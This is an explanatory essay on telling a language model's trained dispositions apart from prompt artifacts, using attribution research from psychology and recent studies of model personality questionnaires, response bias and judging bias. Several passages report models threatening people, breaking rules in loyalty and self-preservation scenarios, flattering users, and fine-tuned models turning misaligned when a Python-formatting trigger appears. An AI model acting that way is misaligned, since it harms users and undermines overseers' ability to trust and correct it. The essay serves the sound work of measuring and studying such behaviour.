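# Trained tendencies of language models and the error of dismissing them as prompt effects

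## The attribution error, its reverse, and how to tell them apart

A language model sometimes responds to a prompt in a way nobody wanted. It may refuse a harmless question about politics, flatter a user whose plan is bad or, in a safety test, threaten someone. People attribute such behavior either to the prompt's wording or setting, or to training, which can give a model a lasting tendency to act that way. If the prompt is the cause, the solution is to reword it or to read less into the test. But a tendency that comes from training will be present in every product that uses the model.

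Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for replies that people or other models rate highly. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. (Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, often on a narrow set of examples.) The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the prompt changes from one conversation to the next. The prompt often begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer, or a company that builds a product on the model, places before the user's first message. Users often cannot see the system prompt, which makes it even harder for them to tell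 where an odd reply came from.

Psychologists worked on the human version of this problem long before. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, had 51 students at Duke University read a short essay on Castro's Cuba and estimate what its author really thought, on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for). Some readers understood that the author had chosen a side freely. They put the pro-Castro author at 59.62 on average and the anti-Castro author at 17.38, as one would expect. Others saw an exam question that told the author which side to take. These readers still put the pro-Castro author at 44.10 and the anti-Castro author at 22.87. Knowing about the assignment cut the gap from about 42 points to 21, when one might think it should have closed it almost completely. (Textbooks often report that a coin toss decided the sides. In the original an exam question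 did, and in the follow-up experiment a debate team's adviser.)

Jones and Harris considered that readers might have taken a fluent argument as a sign of sympathy, since the author had to get the material from somewhere. In a third experiment, with speeches about racial segregation, they made it clear that the speaker had a list of ready-made arguments to draw on, and the side the speech took still affected what listeners thought the speaker believed. They concluded that people do allow for the situation, but perhaps less than a rational analysis would. In 1977, Lee Ross named this tendency the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining behavior by character when the situation produced it. According to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, psychologists have replicated the essay result for more than 30 years. Someone makes this error with a language model when they read a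 threat in a transcript and conclude that the model is vindictive, though the user had asked for a villain's speech.

The reverse attribution error is explaining behavior by the situation (here, the prompt) when a stable disposition helped to produce it. A reader who knows that the exam question dictated the pro-Castro essay would make this error by still saying "it was only the exam" after the same student had praised Castro in answers to ten other questions. Some psychologists arguably made the same error about people when they came to doubt that character traits predict much. The error is especially easy to make with language models because a prompt precedes everything they produce, so there is always some wording to blame. The view that models only play whatever role the prompt calls up makes the error even easier to make.

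### A tendency that needs a trigger

An intact glass is fragile because it would break if struck. On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. A trained disposition is a tendency that training has put into a model's weights, to behave in a certain way *in certain circumstances*. So showing that a behavior happens only under a certain prompt does not by itself refute a disposition, just as a glass is no less fragile because it breaks only when struck.

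Two well-known problems with the simple account matter here. The first is that a disposition can be masked. A glass wrapped in packing material will survive the blow, though on the usual view it is as fragile as before. Similarly, a system prompt that forbids some behavior, or a filter that deletes the offending replies, can mask a model's tendency, so not seeing the behavior is weak evidence that the tendency is absent. The second problem is that an object can break after a blow without being fragile. In one philosophical example, a person who hates styrofoam hears the distinctive sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck and tears the dish apart. In much the same way, a model can write a blackmail note because a user told it to play a blackmailer, without having a tendency to blackmail.

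A real disposition differs from an imitation in its causal basis. David Lewis (1997) held in *Finkish Dispositions* that a disposition such as fragility rests on a property inside the object, which combines with a blow to cause the breaking. Two identical glasses are therefore equally fragile, even if a sorcerer stands ready to save one of them. For a language model, the obvious candidate for the causal basis is the weights. Two copies of the same weights have the same dispositions, even if one runs with a strict system prompt and the other with none.

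The model playing the blackmailer on request also shows a disposition, which is to do as the user says. Everything a model does draws on its weights, so a claim about a disposition is worth arguing over only if it names both the trigger and the behavior. Writing threats when a user asks for them is unremarkable, but writing them when someone gets in the way of the model's task would be notable. A tendency can even consist in following the context. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) separates stationary traits, which stay consistent over a conversation, from reflective ones, which mirror the user or the setting. A model that flatters will praise whatever the user likes, but its readiness to praise may well come from training.

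None of this requires a theory of what goes on in a model's mind, if it has one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough that describing them as having beliefs helps predict what they do, which was less true of early models. The paper leaves the philosophical question open. Descriptions of a model's dispositions can likewise be used to predict its behavior without settling that question.

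Two findings would count against a disposition, though both can mislead. If most models do the same thing under the same prompt, the behavior is weak evidence about any one of them. Jones and Harris similarly pointed out that if everyone favors prohibition, an observer learns nothing about a particular voter from a vote for it. And if the behavior vanishes when someone swaps a synonym or reorders two sentences, the model was probably not responding to the situation that the prompt describes. In either case, the behavior is more likely a prompt artifact, which means that the wording or setting of the input explains it and an observer learns little from it about the particular model.

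### Four tests

Harold Kelley, another social psychologist, proposed in 1967 that people explain behavior much as a statistician would, by checking what it varies with. McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested this by giving Yale students sentences such as "John laughs at the comedian" and telling them whether almost everyone laughs at this comedian, whether John laughs at almost every other comedian, and whether he has almost always laughed at this one. On Kelley's account, observers should attribute the laugh to John when hardly anyone else laughs, he laughs at other comedians too, and he has laughed at this one before. All three kinds of information shifted the students' explanations.

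With a model in John's place and a prompt in the comedian's, researchers can test one model on many prompts and one prompt on many models. They can also run two tests that psychologists could hardly run on John, comparing the same model before and after a change in its training and looking at its internal activity.

If a model's behavior stays the same when a prompt is reworded, the exact words did not cause it. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), which examines whether models explain events by internal or external causes, includes a small check of this kind. Changing the grammar used to introduce a person's identity ("X, a ..." versus "X, who is ...") left the chosen explanation the same in roughly 88 to 97 percent of cases. This rewording is so slight that the result rules out little besides grammar. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tests more variation, with 30 versions of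 each question (three tones times ten wordings of a persona) and, separately, ten repeats of a single version. The repeats matter because a model's word choice is partly random, and a study that does not separate chance from wording will attribute the effects of both to wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its own figure for prompt effects as an upper limit for this reason.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts prompts as rewordings of one another only if they share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. If one of those changes, the model may be facing a different question. Even a perfect rewording test can't show that a behavior is specific to the model tested, because a behavior that survives every version of the prompt may be something that every model does.

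To tell whether a behavior comes from the model or the prompt, researchers have to give the same prompt to many models. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), ten model variants went through scenarios that tempted them to break rules, and their misalignment rates ranged from 22 to 98 percent. The rates for the two types of scenario, loyalty and self-preservation, differed far less, at 75 and 73 percent. The choice of model therefore mattered a great deal. But although one variant stood out at 22 percent, eight of the ten were above 65 percent, which suggests that these scenarios would lead almost any model to misbehave. A high rate in them is then weak evidence about a particular model.

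Models may also agree because training gave them all the same fault. Developers train on similar text with similar methods, so a tendency that every model shares can be a trained disposition in each of them, and comparing finished models will not reveal it.

The most direct of the four tests is to change the training and leave the prompt alone, since this varies the very thing in dispute. Behavior under a single prompt does not settle the matter. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) had models judge one another on a list of loving traits. A small Llama model from Meta scored 1426 unmodified, 1579 with the list in its prompt, and 1573 after fine-tuning on the list. You can't tell from the scores alone which of the two improved versions owed its manner to training, but the difference shows when the special prompt is removed. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language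 Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on behavior typical of depression, such as withdrawing from other people, kept producing the language of fatigue and failure without any special prompt, unlike models that were only instructed to mimic it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and computer code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. With 20 percent flawed code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4 percent of the answers were misaligned. That rose to 22.3 percent when they added a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string. Under that system prompt, the overall rate climbed steadily as the share of flawed code in training increased. The questions and the starting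 model stayed the same, so the climb must come from training.

This complicates the rewording test. The request for Python formatting set off the bad answers because it resembled the training data. But the request looks trivial, so someone who saw the bad answers disappear when it was removed could easily dismiss them as a prompt artifact. In a second experiment, with recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, the trigger was a mention of fishing or the sea.

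The before-and-after test has limits. Outsiders can rarely access a commercial model as it was before a given change, and a real round of post-training changes many things at once. Showing that training *can* produce a behavior also doesn't prove that it did so in the model in question.

That leaves internal activity, which researchers often measure with a probe. A probe is a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal numbers how strongly some feature is present. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) applies one to the motives that a model attributes to people, and describes the drawbacks. The probe measures whatever its example texts define, and the researchers wrote those texts themselves with help from a language model. They studied the mechanism in one open model with 12 billion parameters (weights), and the method can't be used on models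 whose weights are secret. A probe can show that something inside a model correlates with a behavior across prompts, but it doesn't by itself show whether that causes the behavior or which stage of training produced it.

### Splitting the variation

Researchers can combine the comparison across prompts with the comparison across models by putting all the results in one table and asking how much of the variation goes with each. Kelley's own model was an analysis of variance, and the same arithmetic works here. It breaks up the rate at which a model misbehaves under a prompt like this:

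rate = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction

The model effect is the difference between that model's average and the overall average. The prompt effect is the same difference for the prompt. The interaction is the remainder, which is specific to this pairing of model and prompt. Squaring each of these and averaging over all the cells gives three numbers that add up to the total variance. Dividing each number by the total gives the model share, the prompt share and the interaction share.

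Here are two models and three prompts, with invented figures for the fraction of runs in which the model misbehaves.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The overall average is 0.5. Model A averages 0.8 and Model B 0.2, so each is 0.3 from the overall average, and the variance between models is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. The prompts average 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so their squared distances from the overall average are 0.01, 0 and 0.01, which average about 0.0067. The interaction adds nothing, so the total variance is about 0.0967. The model accounts for 0.09 of that, or about 93 percent. Attributing Model A's record to the prompts would therefore be the reverse attribution error.

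Now change the figures.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Model A still misbehaves 90 percent of the time under Prompt 1, but Model B does so 80 percent of the time. Averaged across prompts, Model A misbehaves 50 percent of the time and Model B 40 percent. Averaged across models, the rates for the three prompts are 85, 45 and 5 percent. The model therefore accounts for about 2 percent of the variance and the prompt for about 98 percent. Concluding from Model A's 90 percent rate under Prompt 1 that it has a bad character would be the fundamental attribution error.

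With two prompts and a single high cell, things get more interesting.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The overall average is 0.3. The two models average 0.5 and 0.1, and so do the two prompts, so each model effect and each prompt effect is +0.2 or −0.2. If these effects simply added, Model A under Prompt 1 would misbehave at a rate of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7. Its actual rate is 0.9, a difference of 0.2, and the other cells also differ from their predicted rates by 0.2, up or down. Model, prompt and interaction therefore each contribute 0.2² = 0.04 to the total variance of 0.12, or one third.

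Most real disputes are about tables like this. One side points out that the behavior goes away when the prompt changes, the other that it goes away when the model changes, and both are right. Similarly, John might always laugh at one comedian whom no one else laughs at, and hardly ever laugh at any other. The students in McArthur's study quite often attributed such cases to the person and the stimulus together, and that seems the right answer here as well. A disposition with a trigger produces the same pattern. If you strike one glass and one steel cup and leave another of each alone, only the struck glass will break.

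Some published figures don't separate the interaction from the other effects. Chang and colleagues tested five models with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and attributed 21 percent of the variance in their kindness scores to the model and 79 percent to the persona. Their formula attributes only the variance between the models' averages to the model and assigns the rest, including the interaction, to the persona. For the table with one high cell, it would attribute two thirds of the variance to the prompt, whereas the same calculation starting from the prompts' averages would attribute two thirds to the model. The personas by themselves therefore account for at most 79 percent of the variance in the kindness scores. That figure also depends on the choice of personas, which were meant to be diverse. Five nearly identical personas would presumably have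 left the model with a much larger share.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, do separate the interaction. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness and morality, collecting 74.9 million ratings. The interaction between model and word accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 percent for pleasantness to 34 percent for association with gender. They take this part to be a model's real individuality and treat the model effect as response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the question. That makes sense for ratings, because a model's high scores for every word don't show how it rates any one word relative to the others. But a high rate of misbehavior under every prompt is a concern in its own right, so the model effect can't be set aside as response bias there. Kriegmair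 and Wulff leave open whether the differences they measured predict what the models do outside a rating task.

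## How psychologists once underestimated human character traits

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, many psychologists came to doubt that people have stable characters. The doubt began with Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, which reviewed studies that had measured the same people in two different settings. The two sets of results seldom correlated above .30, or .40 at most, on a scale where 0 means that behavior in one setting doesn't help predict behavior in the other and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. One of these studies, from the 1920s, had tested the honesty of 8,000 schoolchildren. *'…What God and the Angels Know of us?'*, a paper on character in medical law, recounts that children who readily inflated their scores on a written test did not reliably cheat at a puzzle.

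Psychologists who drew the strongest conclusions from such results became known as situationists. David Funder, one of their opponents, summarizes their argument in *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter. Situationists argued that personality predicts behavior only weakly, so situations must matter more. They concluded that personality tests are a waste of time and that people who see stable character traits in others are committing the fundamental attribution error.

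Weak traits don't imply powerful situations. Inferring one from the other means attributing to the situation everything that personality scores leave unexplained, including chance, measurement error and the interaction between person and situation. Chang and colleagues' formula favors the persona in much the same way.

### Situations on the same scale

In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer measured the strength of situational effects by converting the results of famous experiments to correlations. In one experiment, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed someone who seemed to need medical help. About 63 percent of those with time to spare stopped, compared with 10 percent of those in a great hurry. Ignoring plus and minus signs, helping correlated at .39 with hurry and at .38 with the number of bystanders. Stanley Milgram's experiments tested whether volunteers would obey orders to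 give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Obedience correlated at .42 with the victim's isolation and at .36 with how close the authority figure stood.

The classic studies cited to show that situations govern behavior found effects about as large as the correlations that had supposedly discredited traits. A later review put the typical situational effect in social psychology at a correlation of only .21. A correlation of .40 is not small, because by Funder's calculation, a trait score that correlates with behavior at that level predicts it correctly about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

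The comparison is rough, because the size of a situational effect depends on how different the experimenter makes the conditions. Hurrying participants less would presumably have produced a smaller correlation. Still, the comparison removed the main reason for thinking that situations affect behavior more than traits do. Funder (2009) also gives Mischel's book some credit for encouraging psychologists to ask how large an effect is, and not only whether it is statistically significant.

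### One occasion and many

Seymour Epstein had raised a different objection in 1979, in a paper subtitled *On predicting most of the people much of the time*. Most of the low correlations came from measuring single acts, and a single act depends on mood, luck and much else. Epstein showed that measurements of several kinds of behavior and feeling become much more reliable when researchers average them over many occasions.

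The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that people's scores on one occasion have a variance of 1, and that any two occasions correlate at r. Then lasting differences between people account for r of the variance, and whatever was peculiar to the occasion accounts for the other 1 − r. In an average over k occasions, the lasting part is still r, but the rest shrinks to (1 − r)/k because the ups and downs partly cancel. The lasting part therefore makes up r / (r + (1 − r)/k) of the average's variance, which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

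r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The result, r_k, is the reliability of the average, which is its expected correlation with a second average over k new occasions. With r = .30 and k = 10, it is 3 / 3.7, or about .81. The last column of this table converts these reliabilities into the chance that whichever of two people scores higher on one average also scores higher on the next, if scores follow a bell curve.

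| Occasions averaged | Reliability | Same person ahead again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | 60% |
| 2 | .46 | 65% |
| 5 | .68 | 74% |
| 10 | .81 | 80% |
| 100 | .98 | 93% |

Behavior on a single occasion remains hard to predict. A person's average over ten occasions correlates with their behavior on the next one at only about .49, and even knowing their long-run average perfectly would raise the correlation to .55.

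Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested this in daily life. For six weeks, 42 students at the University of Illinois wore watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day, and each time they recorded how they felt and what they were doing, producing 3,512 reports, or about 84 per student. Single responses were rarely highly consistent, but the students' averages were very stable, with correlations over three weeks of .79 for pleasant feelings and .81 for unpleasant ones. These were mostly reports of feelings, which Epstein had found to be steadier than behavior, so the figures may overstate the case for traits.

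*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes similar research on behavior. Participants carried handheld computers for a few weeks and rated several times a day how extraverted, agreeable or conscientious they were being at that moment. A typical person's behavior varied more between occasions than average behavior varied between people. Yet people's averages for one week correlated at about .9 with their averages for another.

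The two findings are consistent. According to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, differences between people account for only 18 to 33 percent of the variance in momentary reports of this kind. Someone who reports five times a day makes 35 reports a week, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, weekly averages of that many reports should correlate at .88 to .95.

Fleeson concludes that both sides were right, the situationists about single moments and their opponents about long stretches of time. On this view, a trait is a distribution of behavior. Everyone is sometimes talkative and sometimes quiet, but each person's distribution has its own center, which hardly changes. Funder writes that the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in line at a government office, while Fleeson doubts that the most talkative people at a party will be the most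 talkative in a seminar. On the distribution view, Fleeson is right about one party and one seminar, but Funder's claim holds much better for averages over many parties and many lines.

### Judging a model by one prompt or a hundred

Suppose that language models' rates of some misbehavior correlate at .30 between any two prompts. (The real figure will vary by behavior, and researchers have to measure it.) One prompt would then be a poor basis for ranking the models. If the ranking changed with the next prompt, a researcher might repeat the situationists' mistake and conclude that the models don't really differ. A ranking based on a hundred prompts would have a reliability of .98.

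The hundred situations have to be different, though. A hundred rewordings of one scenario share whatever is peculiar to that scenario, so their average is good evidence of how the model handles it but much weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

Some situations reveal more about a person's character than others. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* compares situations to exam questions. A question that everyone gets right, or everyone gets wrong, doesn't separate strong students from weak ones. Likewise, the most informative prompts for comparing models are those on which some models misbehave and others don't.

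An average can also hide a tendency that needs a trigger. In the models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned partly on flawed code, the tendency would have averaged close to zero over a hundred prompts without the Python trigger. Mischel later argued that personality researchers had looked for consistency in the wrong places, and that it lies in the pattern of how a person's behavior varies across situations. One child may be aggressive only when adults give orders, and another only when other children tease. Their average aggression could be the same, but someone who knew both patterns could predict a good deal about each child. The pattern often matters more than the average for safety, because a model that behaves well in 99 situations can do serious harm in the hundredth.

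### When it is reasonable to infer a disposition

Situationists also held that ordinary people are wrong to see character in behavior that the situation called for. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, dispute this with the example of a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar while an attendant watches. They suppose that the visitor's generosity, d, and the pressure of the situation, s, together determine how likely a donation is:

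probability of donating = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + d)))

A visitor with generosity d = 1 gives 73 percent of the time when there is no pressure (s = 0), and 92 percent of the time when the attendant's presence adds pressure of 1.5. An observer who knows the pressure and sees a donation can estimate the visitor's generosity using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. If the observer starts from an average generosity of 0, a donation made without pressure raises the best estimate to 0.39. A donation made under strong pressure to give (s = 3) raises it only to 0.08, while one made under equally strong pressure not to give raises it to 0.75. The estimate stays at 0 only if the pressure was so strong that anyone would have given.

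The readers of assigned essays about Castro were in a similar position. Students don't always write what they are told to. In a 1980 study, fewer than 70 percent of those told to support a controversial school policy did so. A student who does write the assigned pro-Castro essay is therefore a little less likely to be a fierce opponent of Castro. Walker and colleagues assumed that 88 percent of neutral students would comply with the assignment, and they calculated much the same pattern of judgments as Jones and Harris had found.

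They chose 88 percent because it seemed plausible, as nobody had asked the original readers how binding they thought the assignment was. Any sensible figure gives the same general pattern, but the size of the inference depends on which figure is used. *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (2022) concedes that a less flattering explanation also fits the data. Readers may have thought that the assignment left the author no choice, and then failed to reason accordingly. People may also misjudge how strong particular situations are. The argument therefore shows that it can be reasonable to infer something about a person from behavior under pressure, but it leaves open whether the readers inferred too much. Similarly, a model's response to a prompt is some evidence about that model, though perhaps very little, unless the prompt would make any model respond in the same way.

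People can also give too much weight to the situation. In 1982, George Quattrone had subjects read an essay on legalizing marijuana, told some of them that the author already held the view it expressed, and asked how much pressure the experiment had put on the author. The author's known opinion was enough to explain the essay, but readers still inferred pressure. Walker and colleagues show that this inference can be reasonable too, since holding an opinion doesn't guarantee that someone will write an essay expressing it, any more than being assigned the essay does. But Quattrone's result suggests that people tend to find a cause wherever they are asked to look for one, so a developer who asks only which words in a prompt set off a bad reply will probably find some.

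### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A single sentence can give a language model another persona, which is not true of people. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) told a model that it was highly extroverted, or that it was introverted, and had it make small talk, negotiate a refund, agree on which artworks to save from a fire and comfort someone. They also did this with four other traits. The extroverted version wrote longer sentences in every setting, but the gap was 3.4 words in small talk and 1.5 in the negotiation. Han and colleagues interpret such variation much as Fleeson would, as a trait showing more in some situations than in others.

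Yet the introvert and extrovert personas ran on the same weights. If a researcher averaged scores across a hundred conversations with the introvert, the result would be very reliable, but it would mostly reflect one sentence in the prompt. Before attributing an average to training, researchers have to vary the situation and also vary or remove the persona.

Sampling is much easier with models. Diener and Larsen needed six weeks to collect 84 reports per student, while a researcher can give a model thousands of prompts in a day, each in a new conversation that earlier answers can't influence. But the students' alarms went off at random moments in their daily lives, whereas a researcher who writes test prompts chooses the situations. If all the prompts are meant to provoke misbehavior, adding more won't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

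Even a good sample of prompts doesn't show which trait the average measures. In the derivation above, r covers everything that lasts from one occasion to the next, including any constant bias in the answers. Averaging removes the noise but leaves the bias, which makes up a larger share of the remaining differences in scores. Diener and Larsen worried that some students liked high numbers, so they measured how each student used the scale and how much each wanted to make a good impression. Correcting for both lowered the stability of pleasant feelings only from .79 to .76, and that of unpleasant ones from .81 to .77. But a model that tends to agree with any statement could get an almost perfectly reliable score for extraversion on a questionnaire where "agree" always counts as the extraverted answer.

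## Personality questionnaires, where the prompt explanation largely holds

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 language models a 300-item personality questionnaire, and five of them gave the same answer to every item. Most of the others were less extreme but still leaned toward agreeing or toward disagreeing.

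By then, researchers had been giving models such questionnaires for several years. *AI Psychometrics* argued that models may, "metaphorically speaking," acquire traits from the human-written text they learn from, so tests designed for people might reveal those traits. A common choice is a questionnaire on the Big Five, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). An early critique, *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*, reported that models' answers differ systematically from typical human ones, so the scores can't mean the same thing for models as for people. Meyer and colleagues worked out how to interpret many of the models' scores.

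### Separating a trait from a habit of agreeing

"I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, because agreeing with it raises the neuroticism score. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreeing with it lowers the score. A worrier will agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. A trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while a response bias pushes them in the same direction.

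Meyer and colleagues express this as a formula for each answer:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), θ is the respondent's trait and b is the response bias. The key k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Over many items the noise averages out, leaving a forward mean of θ + b and a reverse mean of 2m − θ + b. Subtracting one mean from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait, which gives two estimates:

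trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4 on the forward items and 4 on the reverse items. Its estimated trait is 3 + 0/2 = 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 8/2 − 3 = +1. A second model averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items. Its estimated trait is 3 + 2/2 = 4, and its bias is 6/2 − 3 = 0.

Both models would score 4 for neuroticism on a questionnaire with only forward items. With only reverse items, the second model would still score 4, because scorers flip those answers (a 2 becomes a 4), but the first model's 4 would become a 2. Someone could therefore make the first model look anxious or calm by choosing the items.

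### The results for 56 models

The questionnaire has nearly equal numbers of forward and reverse items for each trait, and 20,993 people had already taken it. Respondents' mean scores on the forward and reverse items will correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. The correlation ranged from −.69 to −.82 among people, depending on the trait, and from +.61 to +.81 among models.

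The share of systematic variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, ρ was +.68 among models, which makes the share 84 percent, and −.82 among people, which makes it 9 percent. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the systematic variation between models and 9 to 16 percent between people. Without the five models that never changed their answer, the correlations still imply a share of about 78 to 87 percent among models, so those five don't explain the result.

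Larger models are biased too. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and their bias fell only slightly with size, a drop that could be due to chance. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, and they were less biased than the open ones. The typical proprietary model was about as biased as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Ten is a small sample, and Meyer and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive.

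They also looked at 24 measures of attitude to risk, for a total of 29 instruments. Psychologists usually check whether answers to an instrument's items go together, often with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when they do. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' alphas were .85 to .96, which most researchers would take as good evidence of a real trait. On balanced instruments, the models' answers hardly went together. The correlation between the share of reverse items and the consistency of answers was −.95 for models and −.41 for people. For models, it never got weaker than −.83 across ten ways of presenting the items, such as flipping the order of the answer options.

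The risk battery also included tasks that measure what models do, and these did no better than the questionnaires. In one task, the model chooses between two lotteries labeled A and B. If B is always the riskier lottery, a model that simply favors B will appear to like risk.

The profiles in this study are therefore mostly prompt artifacts, since the direction of the items' wording explains them. If a model scores as neurotic or reckless on a questionnaire with few reverse-worded items, its developer can reasonably attribute the result to the prompt.

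### Small changes of wording and order

Skeptics' second line of evidence is that scores change even when nothing important in the prompt does. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), three equivalent ways of asking the same questions gave the same model significantly different personality scores.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They gave 25 open models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item one on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, collecting more than two million answers. They put the questions in 250 random orders and, separately, wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In most of the experiments, they turned off the randomness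 in the models' word choice so that most variation would come from changes in the prompt. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The paper concludes that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior.

That conclusion seems too strong for a figure of this size. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten, and 5 in the tenth, has a standard deviation of 0.3. A Big Five score averages about nine questions, so if the answers varied independently, the score's standard deviation would be only about 0.1, though a new order could shift several answers at once. Smaller models varied more, so the worry is more serious for them.

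The order of the questions mattered because each model answered them all in a single conversation, so its earlier answers were part of the input. Using the paraphrased questions, Tosato and colleagues compared this setup with a new conversation for each question. Including earlier answers made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much less consistent, but it made the four larger ones more consistent. Asking models to reason before answering usually increased the variation instead of reducing it. Rewriting the items to suit a chatbot, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference.

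Larger models also scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism and the darker traits. A habit of agreeing with everything can't easily explain this, because the Big Five questionnaire includes reverse items, on which agreeing pulls the score back toward the middle. So the largest models seem to respond to the content of the questions. Their scores may be steady partly because they are so close to the end of the scale that they have little room to move.

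*PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and two agent frameworks (software that lets a model carry out tasks in several steps) on a Big Five questionnaire, presenting each item separately and shuffling the answer options. Under neutral conditions, five repeats gave almost the same profile each time. But when the prompt described a recent divorce, the neuroticism score of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rose by 11.6 points, on a scale with a maximum of 60, and its extraversion score fell by 10.3. This is hardly a fault in the model, since a recent divorce would change most people's answers.

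The agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, are better evidence for the skeptics. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they had the same weights as the model on its own. Yet AutoGen's neutral score for openness was between 46 and 50, while CAMEL's was 40.6. When the prompt described a place, such as a restaurant, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points, while AutoGen's fell by nearly 20 for several of the places. The stable baseline that Yu and colleagues measured therefore belongs to the model together with its surrounding instructions and software.

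### What a failed questionnaire leaves open

Meyer and colleagues write in their abstract that the profiles are not properties of the models, which is fair. They also warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. Their tests covered personality and attitudes to risk, with items such as "I like to go to parties" that make little sense for a language model. The tests did not cover whether a model refuses political questions, flatters users or breaks rules to finish a task, so the results are no reason to dismiss tendencies of that kind.

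The figure of 81 to 90 percent also describes only the differences between models, so it can't by itself rule out a strong trait that they all share. If training had made every model equally agreeable, agreeableness would account for none of the variation, and bias could account for nearly all of it. In this study, though, most trait estimates were close to the midpoint, so there was little sign of a strong shared trait.

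The response bias is itself a regularity of the model. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was stable in direction and size, especially across similar instruments. They doubt that it comes from training models to please users, because such training should make every model lean toward agreement, and some lean toward disagreement. They tested only models that had been through post-training, so they couldn't tell which stage of training produced the bias. Still, a tendency to give high numbers when asked to rate a statement is a disposition with a specific trigger and behavior, though not the one the questionnaire was meant to measure.

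Such a habit matters when people use models as judges. Chang and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two replies, then showed them the same pair in reverse order. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever reply came first in 42 percent of pairs, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever came second in 40 percent. When the models first had to comment on each reply separately, those figures fell to 24 and 26 percent respectively. A company that used either model to compare job applications would want to know about this bias, regardless of its view of personality tests.

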